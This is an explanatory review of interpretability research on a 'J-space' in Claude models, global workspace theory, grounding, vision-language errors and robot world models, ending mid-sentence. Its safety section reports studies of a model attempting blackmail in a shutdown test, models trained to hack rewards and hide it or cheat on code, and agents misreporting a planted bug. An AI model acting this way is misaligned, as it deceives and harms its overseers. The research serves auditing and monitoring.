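### Capacity and broadcast

The lens gives coherent results from a little over a third of the way through Sonnet 4.5 until shortly before the end. The last layers mainly represent the next token. In the middle layers, about 25 lens directions are active at a typical position, and they account for at most 10% of the variance in the vector. The rest includes much of the model's grammatical and bookkeeping information.

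The model holds fewer separate thoughts than the 25 directions suggest. When it read a list of unrelated words, only about six were present at any point across all the middle layers combined, and only one or two in any single layer. When the words belonged to one category, nearly all 80 were present after the model had read only the first few, because it was representing the category through its members. When the list changed from animals to colours, the animals largely disappeared after a single colour.

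The network also distributes J-space content unusually widely. At their peak, the blocks that process each token separately amplify J-space directions about ten times as strongly as random directions. Some attention heads, which copy information between tokens, specialise in passing this content along. When the researchers switched off the 1% of heads in the middle layers that did this most, the model named a concept they had planted in its J-space 9% of the time, down from 54%. Its most likely next token changed at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% when they switched off random heads.

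Other researchers have found related structure with a different method. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (Huang and Wang, 2026) reports that Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues, including Shanahan, looked for attention heads that carry information only in combination. They found a core of such heads in the middle layers of trained models but not in untrained ones, and removing them impaired mathematical reasoning more than most other changes did. According to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replicated some of the J-space findings on a model with public weights. These results make it unlikely that the structure is peculiar to Claude.

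### Reading and changing the J-space for safety

The lens can show an assessment that a model never writes down. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a well-known test in which the model, acting as an email assistant, learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut it down that day. Before the model wrote anything, the lens showed "leverage" and "threat", but also "fake" and "fictional".

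To find out whether these signs of test-awareness affected the model's behaviour, the researchers removed the directions for 28 words and word fragments, such as "fake", "scenario" and "simulation". The share of runs in which the model said it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%. The model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs (7%), up from none. In most of the other runs, it still refused and gave ethical reasons. The model's good behaviour on this test therefore depended partly, but not mainly, on representing it as a test.

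The lens also showed signs of hidden goals in two models that researchers had trained to misbehave. One had learned to exploit flaws in how its developers scored its answers, and to conceal this. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared in its J-space even on unrelated prompts, such as a multiplication problem, while neither appeared in a normal version of the model. The other had learned to cheat on coding tasks. At the start of its replies to ordinary coding requests, the lens showed "fake", "secretly" and "fraud". However, these words were already common after the model had trained on documents about cheating, before reinforcement learning taught it to cheat. They may partly reflect those documents, so an auditor shouldn't treat such words as proof of a plan.

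Gurnee and colleagues also tried to change what enters the J-space. They interrupted Haiku 4.5 during each of ten thousand tasks and asked it to reflect on its conduct. To guide these reflections, they gave it principles from Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should behave. They then removed the principles and trained the model only on the reflections, not on better ways to do the tasks.

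In one test, the model took over from an agent that had failed to find a software bug and had planted one instead. The model then had to summarise the agent's progress. Another language model scored the summaries from 0, for admitting the fabrication, to 1, for presenting the bug as real. Reflection training cut the average score from 0.25 to 0.07, although nobody asked the model to reflect during the test. When the researchers removed 176 directions related to ethics and reflection, the score rose to 0.22. The same removal left the model without reflection training at 0.25. This is good evidence that the training worked through the J-space in this case.

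A second test gave a less clear result. The model played roles such as medical consultant, with hidden instructions to mislead the user. Training cut its deception score from 0.38 to 0.05, but removing the relevant directions raised it only to 0.23. Some of the improvement must have come from other words or from changes that the lens doesn't detect.

The lens has a direction only for concepts that are single tokens, so "blackmail" appeared as "black" and a reader had to guess the rest. With a modified version that has about 12,700 whole words, researchers can find "blackmail" directly, but they must choose the vocabulary in advance. Neither version shows how concepts relate to one another, so a list containing "user", "deceive" and "protect" would not show who is deceiving whom. Some readouts also make no sense to the researchers.

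Practised behaviour may bypass the J-space, which is the more serious limit for monitoring. Sonnet 4.5 kept writing Spanish after the swap, and a model that training had rewarded often enough for deception might similarly deceive without any sign in the lens. Gurnee and colleagues therefore present the lens as an addition to other auditing methods and don't claim that a clean readout rules out a harmful plan.

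One result already points to important processing outside the J-space. Huang and Wang describe work by Kawada and Kellis (2026), who studied when a model accepts an answer that someone else supplies. They compared runs in which the model accepted the answer with runs in which it didn't, and swapped parts of the internal state between them. In Llama and Qwen, two families of open models, swapping the part that the Jacobian lens could reconstruct didn't change the acceptance rate, but swapping the rest lowered it. Whether a model accepts outside claims matters for manipulation, and looking only in the J-space would have missed the processing that affected acceptance in these models.

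### How close it is to the brain's workspace

Anthropic invited comments from Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the neuronal version of global workspace theory. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they call the finding a landmark but also identify differences that matter for the comparison with engineered systems. They discussed drafts with the team, and some of their suggestions became experiments, so their commentary is not a detached review.

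The model's workspace may differ from the human one in capacity. Most estimates put human working memory at three or four items, and global workspace theory holds that the workspace can attend to only one representation at a time. The model's twenty-five active directions seemed too many by comparison. Later experiments with word lists brought the numbers closer together, and Dehaene and Naccache suggest that the contents may best be seen as a single context with many facets. They still consider it unclear whether the model's limits resemble human ones. For instance, the model could hold two simple concepts at once, but its multi-step arithmetic got worse when it also had to hold an unrelated concept.

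Another similarity is how information enters the workspace. In the brain, a stimulus that crosses the threshold of awareness sets off a sudden, self-amplifying burst of activity called ignition, while a slightly weaker stimulus fades. In their first draft, Dehaene and Naccache objected that nobody had shown this all-or-none entry in Claude. Anthropic then blended the input vectors of two country names in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". In early layers, the internal state shifted gradually with the proportions of the blend. From the layer where the J-space begins, it stayed close to the state for one country or the other and switched abruptly between them.

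This resembles ignition, but the abrupt switch also appeared in the vector as a whole and was only somewhat sharper in the J-space. The experiment is better evidence that the network settles on one interpretation than that rival contents compete for limited space. How anything enters the J-space is still unknown.

The largest difference from the human workspace is recurrence. Loops between brain regions keep the contents of the human workspace active, and the brain can keep working on a thought without putting it into words. A language model sends each token through its layers once. The sequence of layers can stand in for a short series of brain cycles, as when intermediate sums appear one after another in mental arithmetic. For a longer chain of steps, the model has to write something down and read it back. Dehaene and Naccache also point to the lack of a body and lasting memory, which matter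 mainly for how a system represents itself.

Gurnee and colleagues agree that the resemblance is more functional than architectural. They found no clearly separate input modules competing for access, the part of the theory that engineers have copied most directly.

### From words to images

In one of Anthropic's examples, the model recognises a face in a picture made of typed characters, which it received as text. This example shows that the J-space can hold an interpretation that nobody has put into words, but it does not show that information from a camera would reach the J-space.

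In November 2026, Huang and Wang applied the Multimodal Concept Lens to real images. It extends the Jacobian lens to vision-language models by tracing how image patches in the vision network affect the words the model can output. They used it on nine models from three families, Qwen3-VL, DeepSeek-VL2 and Gemma 3. In Qwen3-VL-8B, which they studied most closely, the lens produced "banana", "apple" and "cup" from single patches of a kitchen scene, in roughly the right places, and sometimes the colours too.

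They then tested whether a question selects what enters the middle layers. They took 100 photographs, chose three objects in each, and wrote a question that pointed to each object without naming it. A trial counted as a success only if the lens ranked the right object above the other two for all three questions. The success rate was close to zero in the early layers and rose sharply in the middle ones. It rose much less when a blank grey image replaced the photograph. All three families showed this kind of selection, which an engineered workspace needs a trained attention mechanism to perform.

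Huang and Wang found that visual concepts are spread over more directions than the one for an object's name. When Qwen3-VL-8B was shown a Canadian flag and asked for the country's capital, it answered "Ottawa". Swapping "Canada" and "Australia" in the model's internal state changed its answer to questions about the country, but not about the capital. The capital changed to "Canberra" only when they replaced a larger component, built from 25 directions for each country, including ones for related words such as "maple". An auditor who searches for one word could therefore miss much of what a model represents about an image.

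A further experiment tested whether the model needs the component that the lens finds. The researchers copied the country component from a run with the flag into a run with a grey image. With 35 directions, this produced the right capital in about 85% of cases. They also did the reverse, replacing the component in the flag run with the one from the grey run. In only 15% of cases, the first change restored the answer and the second removed it. Most of the time, the model could evidently reach the capital by another route.

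In all three families, larger models depended less on the component. Removing what the lens finds may therefore leave other copies of a concept in place, and the model could still use them. The result also limits the comparison with global workspace theory. Huang and Wang showed that visual information is available to several tasks, but they did not identify the mechanism that broadcasts it.

They also watched selection develop in a small training experiment. They froze a vision network and a language model and trained only the connector between them, much as the builders of the global latent workspace do. In their example, an image of a cup and a book, both names became readable early in training. The question began to determine which name stood out only after about 1,000 training steps. Connecting two networks may therefore give them a shared code well before they can control what information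 it carries.

All these readings consist of words, so the lens can't express most of a shape or a texture. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that the J-space is verbal because producing tokens is a language model's only way to act. They predict that a model that can generate images could develop a visual part. By the same reasoning, a network that learned to control a body might represent planned movements in its workspace, which would make that workspace less like Claude's and harder to read as a list of words.

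### Workspaces made of text

A language agent is a program that calls a language model repeatedly and stores observations, memories and plans between calls. This stored text can serve as a workspace because each call reads what earlier calls have written. In *A Case for AI Consciousness* (2024), the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argue that such agents come close to meeting the conditions of global workspace theory. They take the theory to require parallel modules, competition, broadcast, and a workspace that maintains and manipulates its contents. Existing agents have separate routines for perception, memory and planning, and the philosophers argue that modest changes would supply what is missing. They conclude that the resulting agent would be conscious if the theory is correct.

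A critic can reject the theory or deny that passing text between routines is the right sort of broadcast. For safety, the argument matters mainly because it shows how easily an engineer can build the arrangement without any new training. People can also read everything that passes between the calls.

MIRROR, which Nicole Hsing introduced in 2025, has a similar arrangement. Between the turns of a conversation, separate threads track the user's goals, the reasoning so far and what to remember. A controller merges their outputs into one narrative, which another component reads before it replies. Hsing tested MIRROR on conversations in which a user mentions something critical, such as a severe allergy, and asks for a recommendation several turns later. Language models used the earlier information more often with MIRROR than without it. A simpler possible explanation for the gain than competition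 and broadcast is that MIRROR spends additional computation on a summary that includes the allergy.

Reading the messages between the parts of an agent also gives a supervisor less oversight than it seems to, because the parts can leave things out. Each call runs a language model with its own J-space, and the experiments on Claude found assessments there that never appeared in the output.

### What an engineered workspace still adds

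The three kinds of workspace differ most in what can bypass them.

| | Global latent workspace | J-space | Text shared by a language agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Engineers add it | It forms during training | Programmers build it around a model |
| Contents | Vectors that decoders turn into images, text or attributes | Directions that stand for words | Ordinary text |
| What can bypass it | Processing inside each module | Most of the model's processing | Everything inside each model call |
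| Systems tested | Small research models | Commercial and open language models | Commercial and open language models |

A designed workspace could offer a guarantee that the J-space lacks. If modules connect only through the workspace, information from the camera must pass through it to reach the motor controller, and engineers can block it there. In Claude, the J-space shares its vectors with everything else, and the experiments with flags suggest that a concept can reach the answer by several routes. But the guarantee covers only traffic between modules. A large vision network or controller could still develop practised behaviour internally, as Claude's network does outside the J-space.

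An engineered workspace can also hold formats other than words and record which module supplied each input. Both features would help a robot that has to combine touch, vision and planned movement. But the contents would be harder to read, because the J-space can be turned into a list of words with one matrix per layer, while a vector that encodes a grip or a trajectory has no corresponding list.

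Recurrence involves a similar trade-off. Engineers could let a workspace feed back into itself for as long as a problem requires, as the brain does and as the adding system does for a few steps. That would remove a limit on language models, but the limit helps somewhat with oversight. A language model can carry out only so many steps in one pass through its layers, so it has to write down part of any long chain of reasoning, whereas a recurrent workspace could complete the whole chain in vectors.

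Engineers can combine the two kinds. Huang and Wang describe the Global Key-Value Workspace, which Fountas and colleagues, including Wang, presented in 2026. It adds an explicit workspace to already-trained language models. The system selects parts of the model's stored record of earlier tokens, writes them to the workspace and broadcasts the result back to all the parts. This improved reasoning, and selecting fewer parts kept much of the benefit with less computation. Because the underlying model could already reason, the gain measures what an added workspace contributes more directly than a comparison between two small networks trained from scratch. The gain measures ability, though, and a test of the safety claim would have to show that blocking the added channel also stops the model from using the information it carries.

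## What training on perception changes in concepts and errors

According to the claim about errors, a system that has seen and handled things should make fewer mistakes, and more familiar ones, than a system that has only read about them. Researchers have tested parts of this by comparing text-only models with models that also trained on images. Training on images brings some of a model's concepts closer to people's, although models can learn much of the same structure from text alone. It has improved reliability less, and vision-language models make several kinds of error that text-only models can't.

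### Can text alone supply meaning?

In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad posed the symbol grounding problem, which *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) explains as the question of how an AI system's symbols could mean something in themselves, and not only to the people who interpret them. He compared the system to someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, where every definition leads only to more Chinese words. He was criticizing symbolic AI, which manipulates symbols by explicit rules. He thought engineers could solve the problem by combining the symbols with neural networks. The modular designs follow a similar plan.

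The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied a related argument to language models in 2020. They imagined an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two people and learns to imitate their messages. The octopus could keep up small talk, but if one of the people asked for help making a weapon against a bear, it couldn't give useful advice because it had never connected the words to bears or sticks.

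This argument combines a question about reference with a question about ability. Philosophers can dispute whether a model's word "bear" refers to bears even if the model answers every question about bears correctly. Ability matters more for safety, and experiments can test it. *Symbols and grounding in large language models* (2023) proposes comparing the concepts of grounded and ungrounded systems. If nobody can measure a difference, there is little reason to think grounding matters for the task.

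The main reply to Harnad and to Bender and Koller is that people with bodies wrote the text, so its patterns reflect the world they live in. People blind from birth learn a great deal about colour from language. Earlier work cited in *The Grounding Gap* (2026) reports that language models have also recovered part of the structure of human colour perception from text alone. Qiu (2025) reports that human-like concepts can emerge purely from predicting language. *Language writ large* (2025) holds that language models completely lack sensorimotor grounding, but suggests that constraints within language itself, at a very large scale, may explain some of their coherence.

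### How closely models match human concepts

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) made the most detailed comparison in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*. They asked four models to rate about 4,442 words on 18 scales that thousands of people had already used. Seven scales covered qualities such as emotional tone and size, six covered the senses (for example, how much people experience "flower" by smelling), and five covered movements of parts of the body. GPT-3.5 and PaLM were trained only on text, while GPT-4 and Gemini were also trained on images.

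The researchers compared each model with individual people, using agreement between pairs of people as the benchmark. They found no evidence that the models fell short of this benchmark in 16 of 28 comparisons on the non-sensory scales. The same was true of only 4 of 24 comparisons for the senses and 2 of 20 for movement, and all six involved GPT-4. Text is therefore much better at conveying how pleasant or exciting a flower is than how people smell or handle one.

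Visual training seemed to help where the grounding argument predicts it should. Xu and colleagues calculated how closely each scale was related to vision in the human ratings. The strength of that relationship explained 70% of the variation across scales in how much GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5, and 26% of the variation in how much Gemini improved on PaLM. The improvement extended to touch, which is related to vision. However, GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in more than its access to images, and the analysis has only 18 data points for each pair of models. All four models are also several generations old.

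A later experiment weakens the link between matching people's ratings and having perceived anything. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, started with GPT-4o-mini, which accepts images. Its ratings of how visual a word is had a correlation of −0.08 with people's. The researchers then trained it on human ratings, without any additional perceptual input. This raised the correlation between the model's and people's similarity scores for pairs of words, measured across all the scales, from 0.192 to 0.724. Training on Dutch ratings raised it to 0.577 for English words.

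The improvement depended on the format of the training. When Wu and colleagues presented the sensory information as questions and answers, the model did no better than before on 5 of the 11 sensory and movement scales. A model can evidently learn to reproduce human ratings without the experience that people base them on, and may fail to apply the same information when the task changes. *The Grounding Gap* also found a large difference between people and language models in a less structured test, in which 21 models listed properties of abstract concepts. People's answers to such questions draw heavily on bodily, emotional and social experience.

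### Whether vision and language models converge

If text and images lead to the same internal representation, training on perception should change a model's concepts very little. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that they do, because an image and its caption are partial records of the same world, and networks that model either one well should end up with similar representations. The paper acknowledges that different senses may never converge completely, since touch can convey an object's shape but not its colour.

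They tested the idea on 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. A vision model finds the k images it represents as most similar to image i, and a language model does the same for caption i. The score is the share of neighbours that the two sets have in common, averaged over all the pairs:

score = average over i of |Nᵛ(i) ∩ Nᵗ(i)| / k

With k = 10, a score of 0.2 means two of the ten neighbours match. Better language models scored higher with better vision models, although neither had trained on the other's data.

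*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) showed that this result depends heavily on the small size of the collection. Among only 1,024 images, the nearest neighbour of a car may be the only other car. With millions to choose from, the vision model can find a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car. For one vision model paired with one language model, the score with ten neighbours fell from 0.135 on the original collection to 0.008 on 15 million images. Scores for pairs of vision models and pairs of language models stayed between 0.35 and 0.62 as the collections grew.

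Agreement between vision and language models remained stable when the number of neighbours grew with the collection. The two kinds of model therefore share broad categories but arrange the details within them differently. Longer captions increased agreement only up to 100–250 words.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that larger models can also get higher convergence scores by chance, because they have longer vectors and more layers from which to pick the best match. Correcting for this removed most of the apparent convergence in overall structure, though models still agreed on which items are neighbours. Koepke and colleagues reply that comparing ten neighbours out of about a thousand items is a coarse measure, so the remaining agreement may again reflect broad categories.

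The most recent test gives the hypothesis more support. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) found that stronger language models still match vision models more closely than weaker ones do, provided the captions are clean and informative. Across 21 language models, scores on a test of general knowledge correlated with the match to a vision model at 0.66, while mathematics scores showed no significant correlation. The best matches between vision and language scored a little above 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same modality. These tests again used about a thousand images, so they don't answer the objection about fine detail.

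In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) asked whether the J-spaces of different models also match. They fitted a rotation between two models' J-spaces using one set of words, then used it to transfer words they had left out. For example, they took the difference between "elephant" and "dog" from a text-only model and added it to a vision-language model's representation of one half of an image of two dogs. Across a series of these swaps, the vision-language model named the new object in that half 92% of the time, compared with less than 0.1% without the change.

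Because that vision-language model had trained on text as well as images, Murphy and Brostow repeated the test with image classifiers that had never trained on text. The transferred direction had only 23% of the effect of the classifier's own direction, and two-thirds of this effect also reached closely related classes. These classifiers had still learned categories that people chose and named. Vision models trained without such labels showed no clear match in their J-spaces. *The Wittgensteinian Representation Hypothesis* (2026), which compared 58 models, argues that different modalities converge towards the structure of language in particular.

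Perception is therefore most likely to add what captions leave out, such as an object's exact pose. A vision module could also best check a language module on these details, since it would have independent information about them. But the errors of current vision-language models show that a system can have this information and still not use it.

### Describing images that are not there

*Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (2026) studies the clearest case of hallucination in these models, in which a caption mentions an object that isn't in the image. In a more extreme case, the model describes an image that the user never supplied.

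In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions about images in 20 categories and gave them to models without the images. The models included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, all among the strongest in late 2025. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. With the extra instructions common in tests of such models, most did so 90–100% of the time. Newer versions were sometimes worse than older ones.

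Asadi and colleagues repeatedly asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose medical images that didn't exist. It often reported serious conditions, including melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. A patient whose image failed to upload could therefore receive an alarming diagnosis.

The same study tested how much models rely on images when they have them. On six standard benchmarks, four leading models kept 70–80% of their accuracy, on average, when the researchers removed the images. A text-only model with 3 billion parameters, trained on questions about chest X-rays without the X-rays, beat both the leading models and radiologists on a held-out test. It must have used patterns in the questions and answer options.

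Asadi and colleagues suggest that training encourages this behaviour. Training rewards correct answers, and a model with extensive knowledge of language can often work them out from the question without learning to use the image. Their experiments don't identify the internal mechanism, but it seems to involve more than ordinary guessing, because GPT-5.1's accuracy fell in most categories when they told it the image was missing and asked it to guess.

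They also removed every question that at least one of three models had answered correctly without the image. On a microscopy benchmark, this left 23% of the questions, and GPT-5.1's accuracy with images fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, below the 20% expected from guessing among five options. The filter partly explains this low score, because it removes questions whose wording points to the right answer and keeps those whose wording is misleading. Even so, the images were often not enough to correct for the misleading wording.

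One remedy is to ask the question with and without the image and compare the answers. If they are the same, the image may have played no part. In a companion study, a system that ran such checks on several heart-imaging models reduced these inventions to zero without lowering diagnostic accuracy. This somewhat supports modular design, because the individual models still invented images and the checks between them caught the errors.

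### When text and image disagree

Vision-language models also make more errors when their inputs conflict. *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?* (2025) gave models images with captions that didn't match and asked what one of the two showed. Every model did worse than with matching pairs, but some tended to answer from the caption and others from the image.

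Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, explain these differences with a simple rule. A model combines its prior expectation with the evidence from each input, and gives each kind of evidence its own weight. For a choice between two answers, the idea can take this form:

log-odds = prior + wᵢ · image evidence + wₜ · text evidence

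Suppose a blurred photograph favours "cat" by 1 unit, a clear caption favours "dog" by 2, and the prior favours neither. With weights of 0.9 for the image and 0.6 for the text, the total is 0.9 × 1 − 0.6 × 2 = −0.3, so the model answers "dog". It gives images more weight but follows the text here because the photograph provides weaker evidence. The rule also predicted the models' choices for combinations of blurred or damaged inputs that the researchers hadn't used when fitting it.

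The rule can explain a result on counting. *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that when a prompt gives the wrong number of objects, models often correct it if there are few objects, but accept it more often as the true count rises. Larger groups are harder to count, so the image presumably provides weaker evidence.

*The Illusion of Grounding* (2026) measured how much weight four open models gave to an image and to a document that contradicted it. An ideal observer would give each input a weight of 1. The models' weights ranged from 0.59 to 0.90 for images and from 0.61 to 0.78 for text, so all four underused both. Two versions of LLaVA tended to follow the document, while InternVL3 and Qwen2-VL tended to follow the image.

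The study then swapped the concepts in the image and the text. In 28–41% of the pairs, the model named the same concept both times, so it preferred that concept whichever input contained it. Without the swap, this preference could look like trust in the text. Conflicts can also occur without misleading text. *When Words Speak Louder than Images* (2026) describes cases in which models answer from general knowledge when an image shows something unusual.

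Relying more on the image would not solve the problem in general, because the image itself can be wrong. An engineered workspace has the same problem. Its selector can learn to give less weight to a corrupted input, but a false caption is clear and well formed, so the system would need other evidence to reject it.

### Safety training that does not carry over

Developers often build a vision-language model by connecting a vision encoder to a language model that already refuses harmful written requests. Unsafe examples that combine images and text are harder to collect than text-only ones. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) explains that these models therefore get little safety training of their own and rely on what the language model learned from text.

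*MMAligner* (2026) presented the same unsafe requests as text alone and as text with images. In four open models, the refusal rate was 31.61% lower on average when the request included an image. LLaVA and LLaVA-NeXT refused fewer than 5% of the requests with images. After examining the models' answers, the study concluded that their safety mechanism had failed, rather than their ability to recognise the harmful request in the image.

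Some of the safety training transfers from text to images. A refusal direction is a direction in a model's internal vectors that separates requests it refuses from requests it answers. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* found that directions taken from text alone also carry information about the safety of requests with images. Developers can strengthen these directions without retraining the model. But the mere presence of an image may also move the vectors in the refusal direction, so this method can make a model refuse harmless requests.

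*The Uncontrolled Variable* (2026) found that a model's refusals depended on whether an image was attached and on properties of the image unrelated to the request. A safety test that uses only text, or only one style of image, could therefore give a misleading result. Images can also carry hostile instructions, which gives attackers another way to influence a model.

A shared code might help, since it let skills transfer between inputs in the workspace experiments, but those experiments didn't test whether a rule about what to refuse would also transfer.

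### Training on human judgements and brain data

Researchers can train a vision model to organise images as people do, instead of training it on more images. One common test shows people three pictures and asks which is the odd one out. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) found that larger image classifiers were more accurate but did not consistently agree better with people's choices. A linear transformation trained on human choices improved agreement considerably, including for images it hadn't trained on.

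*Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024) used human judgements to change the vision models themselves. Existing models already captured similarities between closely related things, and the researchers wanted them to learn broader relationships too. They generated a large number of human-like similarity judgements and trained vision models to reproduce them. The new models were more accurate on many tasks and coped better with images unlike those in their training data. The largest relative improvement was 123%, which would raise a score of 20% to about 45%, but the typical improvement was smaller.

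The evidence that resembling the brain makes a model more robust is weaker. *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compared 118 vision models on 106 benchmarks, including matches to brain recordings and human behaviour, and tested the models with adversarial attacks. On average, models that matched biological vision more closely resisted the attacks only slightly better, although a few of the benchmarks strongly predicted resistance. Because the study compared existing models, it can't show that training on brain data would make a model more robust.

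It is also uncertain whether making a network more robust makes it more like the brain. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) examined nine networks trained on adversarial images. They matched recordings from V4 and IT, two visual areas of the brain, no better than other networks did. They did resemble one another, so they may share a way of resisting attacks that brains don't use. But *Rethinking Brain Decoding with CLIP* (2026) found that more robust versions of CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, made it easier to identify from brain scans which image a person had seen. The two studies measured similarity in different ways, which may explain the disagreement.

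Brain-like vision might also help a vision-language model resist users who push it towards a false answer. *Gaslight, Gatekeep, V1-V3* (2026) links this resistance to a closer match with the early visual cortex, which processes basic features such as edges. The finding bears more directly on the safety claim than a test with adversarial noise does, but it concerns only one kind of manipulation.

The table covers what researchers have measured in current vision and vision-language models. Robots that learn from their own actions could make some of these errors less often, but they also make physical errors.

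| Error | Effect of perception or human data | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Misjudging the visual qualities of concepts | Reduced by training on images | GPT-4 improved most on vision-related scales, though it also differed from GPT-3.5 in other ways (Xu and colleagues) |
| Failing on unfamiliar images | Reduced by training on human similarity judgements | Relative gains of up to 123% (Muttenthaler and colleagues) |
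| Misjudging how concepts involve movement | Largely unchanged by training on images | Models met the human benchmark in 2 of 20 comparisons (Xu and colleagues) |
| Misreading images with adversarial noise | Little changed by resemblance to biological vision | Weak average correlation across 118 models (*Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*) |
| Describing an image that the user never supplied | New | More than 60% of answers on average (Asadi and colleagues) |
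| Giving the wrong weight to an image or a text that contradicts it | New | All four models underused both inputs (*The Illusion of Grounding*) |
| Answering an unsafe request because it includes an image | New | Refusal rate 31.61% lower on average in four open models (*MMAligner*) |

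## Acting through learned world models and robot policies

A robot can choose a movement by predicting the results of several options and picking the best, or it can use a network that turns camera images directly into movements. Brain-inspired designs usually rely on prediction, while vision-language-action models, which control many of the robots that companies demonstrated in 2026, usually produce movements directly. With either method, a mistake can break something or injure someone before anyone can correct it.

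### Planning with a world model

In a position paper, LeCun (2022) proposed the best-known predictive design, which has six modules. The perception module turns sensor readings into a latent vector that represents the current state. The actor proposes sequences of actions, the world model predicts the states they would lead to, and the cost module scores those states. A short-term memory stores states with their scores, and a configurator prepares the other modules for the current task.

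LeCun (2023), in *Objective-Driven AI*, explained how these modules plan. The method is a form of model predictive control, an established engineering technique. For a camera image x, the system computes

ŝ₀ = Enc(x)  and  ŝₜ₊₁ = f(ŝₜ, aₜ)

and looks for the actions a₀, a₁, … that minimise Σₜ C(ŝₜ), where f is the world model and C is the cost. The actor starts with a guess, and the world model runs once for each action in the sequence. The actor then changes the sequence to lower the total cost, either by following the gradient or by searching through alternatives. The robot carries out only the first action or the first few, takes a new image and plans again.

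A long task has too many small movements to plan this way. LeCun's example is a journey from an office at New York University to Paris. A high-level world model would make coarse, long-range predictions and set subgoals, such as reaching the airport. Lower levels would plan how to get down to the street and find a taxi. In 2023, LeCun's team was still working on this kind of planning with toy problems.

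Because planning takes time, LeCun would also train a fast policy to copy the planner's choices. The agent could then perform familiar tasks without planning. But the fast policy doesn't predict and score outcomes before it acts, so on those tasks the agent would lose the check that makes planning attractive for safety.

LeCun's design has a single world model, so the agent can work deliberately on only one task at a time. He suggests that consciousness results from this limit. The world model's limited capacity resembles that of the workspace in global workspace theory, although the design doesn't depend on that theory.

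### Predicting representations instead of pixels

A world model could predict the next camera image pixel by pixel, but it would spend much of its effort on details that are unpredictable and irrelevant, such as the movement of leaves in the wind. LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, which predicts a representation of the future. If x is what the system has observed so far and y is what happens next, then

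sₓ = Enc(x),  s_y = Enc(y),  ŝ_y = Pred(sₓ, a, z)

Here a is the action, and z stands for whatever x does not determine, such as which way a car ahead will turn. Training reduces the distance D between the prediction ŝ_y and the actual representation s_y. The encoder can omit the leaves because it never has to reconstruct the image.

This freedom can cause collapse, in which the encoder gives every image the same vector, so the prediction is always perfect but the representation is useless. LeCun therefore adds terms to the training objective that keep information in sₓ and s_y. Another term limits the information in z, because otherwise z could contain everything in s_y and the predictor could make its prediction without using x.

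One way to preserve the information is VICReg, whose loss has three parts:

L = λD(s_y, ŝ_y) + μV + νK

V penalizes any number in the vector that varies too little from one example to the next, and K penalizes numbers that vary together. Suppose a representation has two numbers. If the encoder outputs (0, 0) for every image, D is zero but V is large. If it outputs two copies of the same varying number, V is small but K is large. Only an encoder that uses the two numbers for different information can make all three terms small. LeCun prefers this approach to contrastive training, which becomes very inefficient as vectors get longer.

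The global latent workspace avoids collapse differently, by training its decoders to recover each module's original vector. A JEPA doesn't need a decoder, so engineers who want to see its predictions as images have to train one separately.

Assran, Bardes and colleagues tested this approach on robots in *V-JEPA 2* (2025). They trained a network on more than a million hours of internet video to predict representations of hidden parts of each clip. They then trained a world model on less than 62 hours of video from robot arms, together with the arms' movements. For each new task, the researchers gave the robot a picture of the goal. The system tried action sequences in the world model and chose the one whose predicted result was closest to the representation of that picture.

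The system worked on robot arms in two laboratories that had supplied none of the training data. It picked up objects and put them in the right place in 65–80% of attempts, depending on the object. However, it took about 16 seconds to plan each action, and the researchers had to supply pictures of intermediate steps for the longer tasks. It was also sensitive to camera position.

These results give some support to LeCun's argument about data. In *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026), he argues that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the largest chatbot learns from text. After training on video, V-JEPA 2 needed little robot data to learn the effects of an arm's movements. Controlling an arm is still much simpler than the journey to Paris, and the experiments measured ability but not harm.

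### How small errors add up

Suppose a gripper is 10 cm from a cup and has five moves to reach it. The world model predicts that a 2 cm command will move the gripper exactly 2 cm, but the real gripper covers only 90% of the commanded distance.

| Moves made | Predicted position | Actual position without new images | Actual position with a new plan after each move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 cm | 1.8 cm | 1.80 cm |
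| 2 | 4.0 cm | 3.6 cm | 3.65 cm |
| 3 | 6.0 cm | 5.4 cm | 5.55 cm |
| 4 | 8.0 cm | 7.2 cm | 7.55 cm |
| 5 | 10.0 cm | 9.0 cm | 9.76 cm |

If the robot follows the original plan to the end, it stops 1 cm short. If it takes a new image after each move and divides the remaining distance by the remaining moves to set the next move, it stops about 0.24 cm short, although the world model is just as inaccurate.

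Errors grow faster when a wrong state makes the next prediction worse, as happens when a robot starts to lose its balance. If each step adds a new error ε and multiplies the existing error by L, the total after T steps is

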